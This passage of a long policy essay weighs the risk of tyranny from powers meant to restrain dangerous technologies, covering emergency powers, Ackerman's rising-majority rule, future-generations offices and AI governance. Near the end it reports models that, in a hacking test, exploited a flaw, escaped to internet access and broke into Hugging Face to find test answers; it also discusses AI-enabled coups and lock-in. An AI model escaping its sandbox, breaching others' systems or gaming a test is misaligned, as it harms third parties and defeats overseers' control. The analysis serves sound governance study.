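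The reasons behind these results apply to technological risk better than the numbers do. Preparing for an engineered pandemic resembles building flood defences, because its success is invisible and few people receive money from it. Voters may neglect it even more, because floods return often enough to remind them of the danger. An autocrat's subordinates have the same reasons to hide a laboratory accident as a bad harvest, and Soviet officials hid the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

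A system whose rulers vary widely is also more dangerous when the harm is permanent, as with extinction, because a successor can't repair it the way Deng could repair much of Mao's damage to the economy. As an invented example, suppose every leader of a democracy runs a 1% risk of catastrophe while in office. In an autocracy, nine rulers out of ten are more careful and run a risk of only 0.2%, but the tenth runs a risk of 20%. The autocracy is safer under most of its rulers, yet its average risk is about 2.2%, more than twice the democracy's. The example leaves out the possibility that a democracy elects a reckless leader too.

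The strongest argument for autocracy is its speed in an emergency, but Covid-19 shows the limits of that advantage. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease. The government did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. It then sealed off the city within days and largely contained the virus until late 2022, while America and Britain suffered far more deaths per person. But Taiwan and New Zealand, which had elected governments, also kept deaths very low for the first two years.

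Another reason for caution in applying these results to the most dangerous technologies is that democracies may control them in ways that are not very democratic. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Van Buuren examined several views of what nuclear strategy requires and concluded that none made weapons policy sufficiently compatible with democracy. Evidence about how elected governments handle floods and pensions may therefore be a poor guide to a decision that a president would make in secret with a handful of advisers.

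## How could power to restrain technology be abused?

A president who can order a nuclear strike without asking Congress already holds a power that almost nobody can check. An office able to stop every dangerous technology would need wider powers, such as those to enter laboratories, read private messages and close companies. Officials have misused narrower versions of these powers many times, and misuse on this scale might also become permanent.

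### Who would want the job?

An office with the power to restrain technology could attract people who want to control their rivals as well as biologists who care about laboratory safety, and those seeking control can talk about safety just as convincingly. In 1922 the Soviet Communist Party made Joseph Stalin its general secretary, a post his colleagues regarded as dull office work. The post let him choose officials across the country, and he chose people who would owe him their careers. Within a year Lenin wanted him removed but was too ill to bring it about.

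The longer an office with the power to restrain technology lasts, the more likely it is that at least one of its heads will abuse that power. Suppose a new head takes over every eight years, and each has a 5% chance of seriously abusing the post. Over about a century, with 12 heads, the chance that at least one does so is 46%.

Ambition doesn't disqualify anyone from an office with the power to restrain technology, since an unambitious person probably couldn't stand up to a powerful industry. Not every abuser plans the abuse in advance. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, suggests that many people would seize power only if they found themselves able to. If so, choosing officeholders carefully isn't enough, because the office can tempt someone who took it for good reasons.

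### What subordinates don't report

People tend to tell a ruler what he wants to hear when he can punish any of them. Mao's inflated harvest figures had a Soviet precedent. The census of January 1937 counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than Stalin expected, largely because of the famine of 1932–33. His government suppressed the results, arrested the statisticians in charge and shot several of them. Their successors reported 170 million in 1939.

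The same problem affects dangerous technology. In 1983 Soviet engineers found that lowering the control rods into a Chernobyl-type reactor, which should shut it down, could briefly increase its power. Nobody corrected the flaw, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know how serious it was when they pressed the shutdown button in April 1986. That August the Soviet government told an international meeting that the operators were mainly to blame. International experts did not revise this account until 1992.

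Democracies also ignore bad news. In January 1986 NASA's managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after engineers had warned that its seals might fail in the cold, and seven astronauts died. But a public commission explained the failure within five months.

An agency that controlled technology could underestimate or overestimate its dangers. The agency's laboratories would have reason to hide accidents, while its officials might exaggerate dangers to protect their budget. If the agency could also silence outside scientists, its leaders would have trouble discovering either mistake.

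### Surveillance finds new targets

Bostrom's wearable cameras would be used to detect people building weapons of mass destruction. Officials have used real systems with equally defensible purposes for other ends. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people in China needed a green code on their phones to travel or enter public buildings, and a red code meant a risk of infection. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 people whose savings had been frozen by rural banks, including some who were planning to protest. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials.

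Such abuse can happen in democracies too. In 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy let the FBI tap Martin Luther King's phones because one of King's advisers was suspected of communist ties. The bureau then recorded King's private life with hidden microphones, and in 1964 it sent him an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself.

The FBI needed agents to listen to the recordings, which limited how many people it could watch. AI could remove this limit. The Windows on Theory post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues showing that language models can identify anonymous people from ordinary text on a large scale. Forethought adds that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's tax returns examined for small errors while leaving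 his supporters alone.

Windows on Theory points out that a human tax official goes home, reads the news and can work out that someone chose the audit targets for political reasons, whereas a language model begins each task without that background. An AI system could therefore conduct every audit properly and still help to persecute a government's opponents. Its developer could supply the missing background, but whoever controls the system might then control what it learns about its orders.

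### Exemptions for the controller

A ban on a technology usually leaves someone still in possession of it. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their samples of the virus or sent them to one of two laboratories, in the United States and the Soviet Union. WHO members first planned to destroy these last samples in 1993, but they have repeatedly postponed doing so. Scientists had a legitimate reason to keep live virus, which they wanted for testing vaccines and drugs. But the Soviet Union was secretly preparing smallpox as a weapon while it held its samples.

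Exempting someone from a restriction on a dangerous technology gives them an advantage over everyone else. It also leaves some of the original danger in place, because even honest custodians can have accidents. The last person known to have died of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer who caught it in 1978 in a building in Birmingham that housed a smallpox laboratory.

With AI, this advantage could be very large. Forethought expects developers to withhold the most dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons and breaking into computers, from the public and perhaps from most of their own employees. Chief executives and heads of state could still demand access, and few people could refuse them. A restriction introduced for safety would then concentrate these capabilities among a few people.

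Critics already see this happening in AI. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) accepts that AI might help people build biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work on the most capable systems. It calls for a well-funded public research effort instead. In July, employees of AI companies organised a letter asking the American government to support slowing development. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) criticises the letter, arguing that government-backed restraint could make those same companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules.

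Giving a government control over a technology may only change who is exempt from the restrictions. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, describes a dispute between the US Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic. Their contract restricted the use of Anthropic's system, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human involvement. In late 2025 an official decided that these terms were too burdensome. After talks failed, the department cancelled the contract and declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies such as China's Huawei.

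The department could fairly reply that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to defend a country. But a government that sets its own limits can also remove them. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reproduces a September 2026 CBS exchange in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he feared that a government acting alone could misuse AI as readily as any one company. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by several democracies. He has a commercial interest in keeping his company out of government hands, but his point about a single government doesn't depend on that interest.

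### Emergencies that do not end

Governments often gain new powers during a crisis and are expected to give them up afterwards. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later presidents have kept renewing the emergency, mainly as a legal basis for sanctions. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of 2015 and ended it almost two years later, but only once parliament had written some of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

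In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode, or become less democratic, under a state of emergency. Their revised version in 2021 put the figure at 75%. If a country would otherwise have a 5% chance of eroding in a given year, these figures would raise it to about 8% or 9%, so most democracies under a state of emergency would still not erode that year.

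Lührmann and Rooney (2020) explain in *Autocratization by Decree* that a state of emergency lets a leader bypass democratic restraints while appearing to follow the constitution. Turkey's government declared one after a failed coup in July 2016 and kept it in place for two years. During that time, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree and won a referendum that greatly strengthened the presidency.

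The statistics don't prove that emergencies cause the decline. Terrorism or an economic collapse can weaken democracy directly and also lead a government to declare an emergency. Leaders who already intend to weaken democracy may also be more willing to declare an emergency. Turkey's government, for example, had pressured courts and newspapers for years before the coup attempt. Lührmann and Rooney's comparison with a fever allows for this, since a fever can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

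A country with strong institutions may recover more easily. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, Lührmann and Rooney judged American democracy much more robust than Turkey's but still considered the declaration a real risk. Joe Biden ended that emergency on his first day in office, and Trump declared another on the day he returned in 2025.

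The main problem may lie outside formal declarations of emergency. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* includes emergency powers among the ways terrorist attacks could damage democracy, but tentatively gives more weight to the growth of the state's security apparatus and to the effect on politics. It also warns that there is little good evidence on the subject. An analysis by the Israel Democracy Institute argues that a series of presidential orders has given India something close to undeclared rule by decree under Prime Minister Narendra Modi. A law that only required every emergency to expire would fail to address much of this.

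An emergency over a dangerous technology would be especially hard to end, because people who have learned to make a deadly germ can't unlearn it. A government could truthfully say every year that the danger remained, and it would be right to keep some protection. Citizens would have to judge whether each power was still necessary, possibly without seeing the secret evidence for it.

### Why past tyrannies ended

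Most abuses of power have eventually ended, but the damage was often enormous. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million people in less than a century. Lock-in would be worse because a tyranny would become so stable that later generations could not change it. A leader who caused lock-in would fail even Jonas's minimum standard of leaving successors able to govern themselves.

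In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked what had prevented lock-in so far. War destroyed Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China softened after their rulers died. A successor may not share his predecessor's beliefs, and may have spent years afraid of him. Nikita Khrushchev, for example, denounced Stalin's crimes in 1956, three years after Stalin's death.

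In a summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a totalitarian state falls behind its foreign rivals if it shuts out the rest of the world. But if it lets officials and scientists learn from freer countries, some of its possible future leaders will lose faith in the system. Alexander Yakovlev, for example, spent ten years as the Soviet ambassador to Canada before becoming one of the main architects of Gorbachev's reforms.

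A world government could end this dilemma, because it would have no freer country to learn from or compete with. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists technologies that Caplan thought could also help a tyranny last, including better surveillance, ways of altering people's behaviour, and medicine that kept a dictator alive much longer. A government trying to prevent a catastrophe might also want some of these.

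Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. He thought the chance would fall to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not shrink, and rise to 25% if only one country remained. He admits in an extract on Econlib (2008) that the answer involves guesswork. The exact figures deserve little trust, but the large gap between the last two shows how much he relied on foreign rivals as a safeguard.

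North Korea suggests that the safeguard is weaker than Caplan hoped. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, despite a much richer democracy just across the border. The family has done this by keeping most North Koreans isolated and poor. As Caplan could point out, North Korea has fallen far behind, but its nuclear weapons now help protect it from the usual consequences.

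Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could make institutions last far longer than any dynasty. A constitution changes in practice because the people who interpret it die and their successors read it differently. A computer can store an AI system's goals as exact data, keep many copies and restore any damaged copy. The system could therefore enforce the same goals as long as it had hardware and electricity. They think such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

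Using AI to make a political settlement permanent would require systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Preserving a rule exactly also doesn't settle how to apply it in circumstances its makers never imagined, though an AI system that understood their intentions might work that out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such stability is feasible, and it could preserve good arrangements as well as bad ones. Even a well-meant permanent settlement, though, would prevent later generations from correcting its mistakes.

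### Ruling without soldiers or officials

A tyrant has to obtain power before he can entrench his rule, and he has always needed other people to obtain it. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city. The elite troops they expected to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup collapsed in three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If robots and software replaced soldiers and civil servants, a leader would no longer have to persuade, pay or frighten them. The systems might be openly designed to obey one person even when the orders broke the law, perhaps because a head of state had insisted on it during a rushed purchase. They might also be secretly designed to serve someone who had helped to build them. Even if the systems weren't designed to favour anyone, a small group with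 sole access to far better AI could outmanoeuvre everyone else.

There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but few in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove this protection, and a usurper wouldn't need to replace the entire army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, when they could stop the rest of the army from intervening.

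Strikes might also become ineffective if machines could do the strikers' jobs. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), which Ball wrote after joining OpenAI, argues that people could lose their leverage as taxpayers in the same way. It cites David Hume's observation that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. States have needed people to fight, administer and pay taxes, which has given the population some bargaining power. A government that drew its revenue from data centres and relied on machines for force could ignore public opinion much more safely, even if it still held elections.

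The argument assumes that AI will become far more capable than the systems of 2025 and that governments will be willing to put it in charge of weapons. For some time, a usurper would still need people to run power stations, make chips and repair robots, and those people could refuse. But their power would shrink gradually, and there might be no obvious moment to object. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* treats Elon Musk's plans to replace American civil servants with AI as an early sign of the danger, but argues that a different administration could use the same technology for the public good.

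An effort to keep AI out of dangerous hands could make it easier to seize power. Governments might merge the leading companies into one national project to protect the technology from terrorists and rival states. Forethought warns that this would remove competitors who could expose or resist a plot, and recommends a merger only if other risks make it necessary.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous author nonplus, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field, arrives this century and reliably obeys its controllers. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only an AI company's leader contribute less, about 8 percentage points, mainly because a company would first have to get past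 its own government.

These numbers come largely from intuition, and another author could easily halve or double them. The reasoning about governments is more useful. A government can stop a company that becomes too powerful, but if the government itself is the danger, only other governments or its own agencies may be strong enough to stop it.

Refusing to create central power wouldn't necessarily keep power dispersed. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that better AI has required ever larger data centres, which few companies can afford, and warns that concentration could be "the default path". If so, tyranny would be a risk with or without a powerful regulator, and the question is how much the regulator would add to it. Ball rejects the most extreme decentralisation, because a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would also be badly balanced.

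### Two risks over a century

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) puts the case for accepting more state power. Communist countries had little ordinary crime because everyone was afraid of the state, but poverty and oppression vastly outweighed this advantage. He thinks they outweighed it only because individual criminals could do limited damage, and he expects technology to change that.

Whether strong central power is worth accepting depends on how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe and how much risk of tyranny it would add. Suppose that without it, the risk of a technological catastrophe is 0.2% a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 years is then 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. Suppose also that central power would cut the yearly risk to 0.05% but add a new risk of permanent tyranny.

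| Arrangement | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Added yearly risk of tyranny | Chance of either within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strong central power | 0.2% | None | 18% |
| Central power, less prone to abuse | 0.05% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Central power, more prone to abuse | 0.05% | 0.3% | 30% |

In this example, central power removes 0.15 percentage points of yearly risk, so it makes the century safer only if the tyranny risk it adds is below 0.15% a year. All the inputs are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the answer.

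The table also treats the two disasters as equally bad. The break-even point would rise to about 0.3% a year if permanent tyranny were half as bad as the catastrophe, and fall to about 0.075% if it were twice as bad. Jonas's rule forbids causing either extinction or permanent subjugation, but it provides no way to compare them.

How bad a pandemic or a tyranny would be depends largely on whether people could recover from it. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, yet the survivors might rebuild within a few generations. A tyranny that kept power for thousands of years could be worse, though many people would still prefer it to extinction. A dictatorship that collapsed after 20 years would be terrible, but it wouldn't belong in the table's column for permanent tyranny.

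The published guesses fall on both sides of the break-even point. Caplan's 25% for a world with only one country, spread evenly over 1,000 years, is about 0.03% a year, well below break-even, while the 23% from nonplus, spread over a single century, is about 0.26% a year, well above it. Caplan was writing before modern AI, and nonplus assumes that superintelligence will arrive. Both estimated the total danger, but the calculation needs the extra danger from a particular set of powers.

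That extra danger may change over time. An inspection agency that looked safe when it depended on thousands of human officers could become much more dangerous if a later government replaced them with machines, even if the law that created it stayed the same.

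## Can leaders be given enough power and still be held to account?

An end date on emergency power is the oldest protection against a leader who won't give it back. Other protections limit what the power covers, require someone else's agreement, or let outsiders inspect the people who hold it. All of them make abuse harder, but they work much better against an official who wants to stay within the law than against one who commands an army.

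### Six months in Rome

For about three centuries, the Roman Republic could appoint a *dictator* to deal with a crisis. The Senate asked the two consuls, who governed for a year at a time, to choose someone other than themselves. Because this put somebody else above them, the consuls had little reason to agree unless the danger was real. The dictator could order executions, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. He had to leave within six months, and nobody could renew his term. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, counts about ninety dictators and says that none broke the time limit.

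The Romans stopped appointing dictators after their war with Hannibal. When Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, he had just won a civil war and his army controlled Rome. A new law made him dictator with no end date and approved the killings he had already ordered. He resigned within three years, but only because he chose to. Julius Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, then for a year. In 46 BC he received a ten-year term, and early in 44 BC he became dictator for life, a few weeks before senators murdered him.

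Rome's six-month limit on dictators worked while their soldiers were citizens who expected to go home after the campaign. By Sulla's time, many soldiers relied on their general for pay and land, and nobody in Rome could make Sulla leave office. A modern time limit also needs people able to enforce it, which is why replacing soldiers with machines would be so dangerous.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

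Bruce Ackerman, an American law professor, wrote his proposal after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He expected more attacks and feared that each would produce repressive laws that outlasted the panic. He admired the Roman system but thought it would be odd to replace an experienced prime minister with a temporary dictator at the worst possible moment.

Ackerman also rejected a fixed end date. Poland's president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days, and parliament can extend it once, by 60 days. The emergency must then end, even if the danger continues. Ackerman thought officials would break the law in that case. Renewal by simple majority, by contrast, makes an emergency too easy to prolong. Israel's parliament can renew its official state of emergency this way every year, and the country has been in one since its creation.

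Ackerman proposes making emergency powers increasingly hard to renew. The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, and for two weeks at most if it isn't. A simple majority of the legislature can then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

Suppose a government holds 55 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and terrorists release a germ on 1 March while parliament is sitting.

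| Date of vote | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 51 | 90 | Two more months |
| 8 May | 60 | 82 | Two more months |
| 8 July | 70 | 74 | Two more months |
| 8 September | 80 | 79 | The emergency ends |

The government could have won only the first vote by itself. It needed at least five opposition votes in May, 15 in July and 25 in September, when 21 members were enough to stop it. It can't immediately declare another emergency either, because the threshold comes down as slowly as it went up. A new declaration would need 80 votes until November, 70 until January and 60 until March, so the government would have to wait six months before it could declare one without opposition votes.

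Ackerman expected the rule to improve behaviour from the start, because a president who will need opposition votes in July has a reason not to abuse people in April. But the president also has a reason to hide any abuse. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and those committees would have immediate access to every document. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing party would pick the one it disliked least. After the emergency, another opposition-led inquiry would have a year to publish a report.

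High voting thresholds fail as a check when one party can meet them alone. South Africa's constitution requires 60% of the National Assembly to extend a state of emergency beyond its first few months. When Ackerman praised this rule, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to meet the threshold by itself. The party won only 159 seats in 2024, so the rule now gives much more protection. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's governing coalition had the two-thirds majority needed to extend a state of emergency over the war in Ukraine, and extended it repeatedly from 2022.

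Ackerman also assumed that the danger would fade. He was writing about occasional terrorist attacks, which he thought did not threaten the existence of established Western democracies. But instructions for making a deadly germ would be just as dangerous six months later. One remedy is to apply Ackerman's rule to only some of the powers. The power to detain people without the usual evidence would stay under his rule and soon lapse, while a requirement that firms check orders for synthetic DNA could go into an ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority and has no end date.

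### Narrow powers and outside checks

A law can also limit an office's power to a list of named activities. This should stop officials from using a weapons law against protesters, if the law's wording is as narrow as its purpose. In October 2008 the British government used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank. Nobody accused the bank of terrorism, but the Act also covered foreign actions that could harm the British economy.

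A narrow list, however, can miss new dangers. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any poison as a weapon, but countries have to declare only certain listed chemicals to its inspectors. The list did not include the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, until 2020, two years after one was used in an attack in Salisbury. Letting the office add items to its own list would fix the delay but remove most of the list's protection against abuse of power. A better compromise is to let the office add an item for a few months while the legislature decides whether to keep it.

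Requiring two bodies to consent stops one leader from acting alone, but it does little if the same party controls both. It also matters which decision needs their consent. In Germany, two-thirds of the Bundestag, the main chamber of parliament, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, must agree to declare a "state of defence". Both must also agree to end it, so either chamber can prolong the emergency against the other's wishes. To protect liberty, a constitution should require both to agree to continue the emergency.

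Courts can stop a plainly illegal order, but judges may be as frightened as everyone else. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the west coast, in an opinion by Hugo Black, whom Ackerman calls a great civil libertarian. The court did not repudiate that decision until 2018. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The court ruled against him eight weeks later, again in an opinion by Black, and Truman gave the mills back.

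Outside inspectors can find abuses that officials would rather hide, but only in places they know about. The World Health Organization inspects the two laboratories that officially keep smallpox virus, and an expert committee reviews their experiments. In 2014, American scientists clearing out a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s that inspectors hadn't known about.

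Such an office attracts the wrong people when it exempts them from the rules, and one remedy is to make the rules bind the controller too. *d/acc: one year later* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a rule of this kind for an emergency pause in AI. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new permission every week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not shut down everyone else's computers and keep their allies' running. The rule would not stop a government from secretly making chips that worked without the permission. Any one of the three bodies could also force a shutdown against the wishes of the other two.

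### Offices for people not yet born

These limits protect living citizens from their leaders. Several countries have also created bodies to make leaders consider future generations, with very different powers.

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members, all members of parliament, study long-term trends and new technologies, and respond to a report on the future that the government produces once per term. The committee rarely handles bills and cannot block them. Its influence depends on persuading other politicians and is hard to measure.

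Israel gave its office more power. In 2001 its parliament created a Commission for Future Generations under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, who could demand information from ministries and delay bills by asking for time to give an opinion on them. Members of parliament complained about the cost and the interference. They did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and they abolished the commission in 2010.

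Hungary elected Sándor Fülöp as its ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints, obtain documents and seek the suspension of decisions that threatened serious environmental damage. After Viktor Orbán's coalition won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, it wrote a new constitution that replaced the separate post with a deputy in a general ombudsman's office. The deputy could still speak publicly but was much less independent.

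The Welsh system relies mostly on persuasion. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the needs of future generations. It also created a commissioner, whose strongest power is a "section 20" review. A public body must cooperate with the review and respond to its recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, carried out two reviews and said that the threat of one was sometimes enough to make public bodies act.

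The Act's best-known success may be stopping a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport, which Howe opposed and the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled in 2019. But Drakeford also thought the road cost too much, so the Act may not have been decisive. In *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, Price credits the commissioner's office with influence on schools, transport and river pollution, though he relies largely on the office's own account. He also describes a seaweed farm that used the Act to win an appeal against a short-term licence.

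*Fit for the Future?* (March 2026), a report by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, judged progress mixed and change too slow. Few citizens knew about the Act. The commissioner had about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spent almost £30 billion. Ministers also controlled his budget, and a change in accounting rules had stopped him from saving money for section 20 reviews. The committee asked the next government to consider giving parliament control of his appointment and funding, and letting him bring legal challenges. It was wary of going much further, and had heard evidence about what had happened to Israel's commission.

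After Wales elected a new government in May 2026, the current commissioner, Walker, welcomed its plans on food, renewable energy and nature, which reflected some of his recommendations (*A Warning from the Future*, 2026). He had also wanted the Senedd to create a committee like Finland's (Business News Wales, *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*). In November he asked ministers to stop approving AI data centres until national guidance was in place. His office's poll had found that 66% of people in Wales were concerned about the centres' use of water, energy and other natural resources (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). On 2 December the government said it was exploring another data centre, at a former opencast mine (Shipton, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). The commissioner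 could not make ministers wait, though exploring a project isn't approving it and they may have good economic reasons.

In September 2024, members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which commits them to take long-term interests into account but gives nobody the power to enforce this. They plan to review progress at a summit in 2028. The UN has also proposed a special envoy for future generations, who could advise governments but not overrule them.

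The offices that could obstruct governments lost their power, and the ones that mostly advise have survived. Four national examples are too few to prove a rule, and Orbán's government weakened many other checks at the same time. But a majority has an obvious reason to abolish an office that delays its bills. Writing the office into the constitution would make this harder, although Hungary's government had enough votes to replace the whole constitution. Constitutional protection would also shield a bad commissioner, and people in 2150 could not vote her out for misjudging their needs.

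### Many centres instead of one

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009) that it was a mistake to wait for a single authority, because cities, regions, firms and countries could begin cutting emissions without a global treaty. Many measures bring local benefits, such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills. If one city's policy fails, others can avoid copying it, whereas a mistake by a world authority affects everyone. Power also stays divided, so a tyrant who takes over one government still has rivals.

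This approach works when every contribution helps. If 200 countries produce equal emissions and 198 of them halve theirs, the world gets 99% of the reduction it would get from all 200. But the approach fails when a single release could kill millions. If each of the 200 had an independent 99% chance of preventing such a release, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only about 13%. Raising each country's chance to 99.9% would raise the overall chance to 82%, but the remaining 18% risk would still be too high.

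Buterin's answer to this problem is to rely less on everyone's good behaviour. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called for faster work on technologies that help people defend themselves without giving anyone power over them, such as better ventilation, vaccines, secure software and local energy supplies. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and so helped its people govern themselves. A good air filter makes a family safer even if a distant government ignores its treaties. A single defector can defeat a system of local bans, but would still need a weapon that gets past these defences.

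Where such a defence exists and people can afford it, it is better than a powerful controller because it leaves much less power to abuse. But somebody has to pay for it. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters did not reward spending on disaster preparedness, and poorer countries may have no money for such defences. Even Buterin kept his emergency pause in reserve in case defences arrive too slowly.

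### When a limit delays a necessary act

Anyone who can block a tyrant can also block a leader who is right. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Nobles valued this *liberum veto* as protection against ambitious kings, but foreign powers learned to bribe deputies to use it. During the 30-year reign of Augustus III, only one parliament passed any laws. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, but Russia, Prussia and Austria had already taken part of the country, and by 1795 they had taken the rest.

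A milder check has a smaller version of the same cost. Suppose a leader makes 100 requests to use emergency powers, of which 90 are justified and ten are abusive. A review body approves 95% of the justified requests and 20% of the abusive ones. If a second body with the same record must also agree, and judges independently, the results change as follows:

| Who must agree | Justified requests refused | Abusive requests approved |
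|---|---|---|
| One body | 4.5 | 2 |
| Two bodies | 8.8 | 0.4 |

The second body blocks about 4.3 more necessary acts and stops 1.6 more abuses. With these invented numbers, it is worth having only if the average abuse does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as blocking a necessary act. That is likely for a request to detain people indefinitely, but not for a request to close a laboratory for three days while a germ is spreading.

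So the check should depend on what the leader wants to do. One official should be able to stop a shipment of DNA or close a laboratory for a week, because a mistake would do fairly little harm and be easy to reverse. Keeping the laboratory closed should require more people to agree, as in Ackerman's system. Acts that nobody can undo should require the most agreement before they begin. This lets leaders act quickly where speed usually matters most, though it can't help if the only way to prevent a catastrophe is to do something irreversible immediately.

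Two other law professors whom Ackerman discusses, Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, suggested that officials in a desperate emergency might do better to break the law openly and accept the consequences. Citizens could later forgive them or let the courts punish them, and the law would stay unchanged. Ackerman replied that a government which treated lawbreaking as a virtue might cause more panic and never return to the rules. The proposal also requires a public that is free to refuse forgiveness. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court without asking Congress. Congress authorised the suspension two years later, but Lincoln's own party controlled Congress.

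None of these arrangements fully solves the case that worried Bostrom most, a weapon that anyone could make at home and no defence could stop. The danger would be permanent, and the surveillance needed to contain it would be too intrusive to treat as ordinary law. People would lose their protection if its legal authority expired, but without an expiry date they would have to rely on courts, inspectors and divided control for as long as the danger lasted, while each new government took over the surveillance system.

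## How are political leaders handling advanced AI?

No government polices AI as strictly as Bostrom thought might be necessary if a discovery were dangerous enough. The United States relies mainly on companies' promises, the European Union has an AI law backed by fines, and the United States and China have agreed to alert each other to serious incidents. Researchers and some AI companies have asked for much stronger controls.

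Their requests became more urgent in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software around them and reached a machine with internet access. They identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a possible source of the test answers and broke in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

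### A brake that nobody has built

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a short letter published on 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of companies working on *frontier AI*, the most capable systems at a given time, warned that companies might be close to automating AI research. AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, much as a refiner that stopped adding lead to petrol would have lost customers. The signatories therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

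They did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about who should operate the brake. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing one voluntarily, before the government got involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning to panicking. Whoever operated a working brake would have considerable power, because they would have to know what each company was doing with its computers and be able to make it stop.

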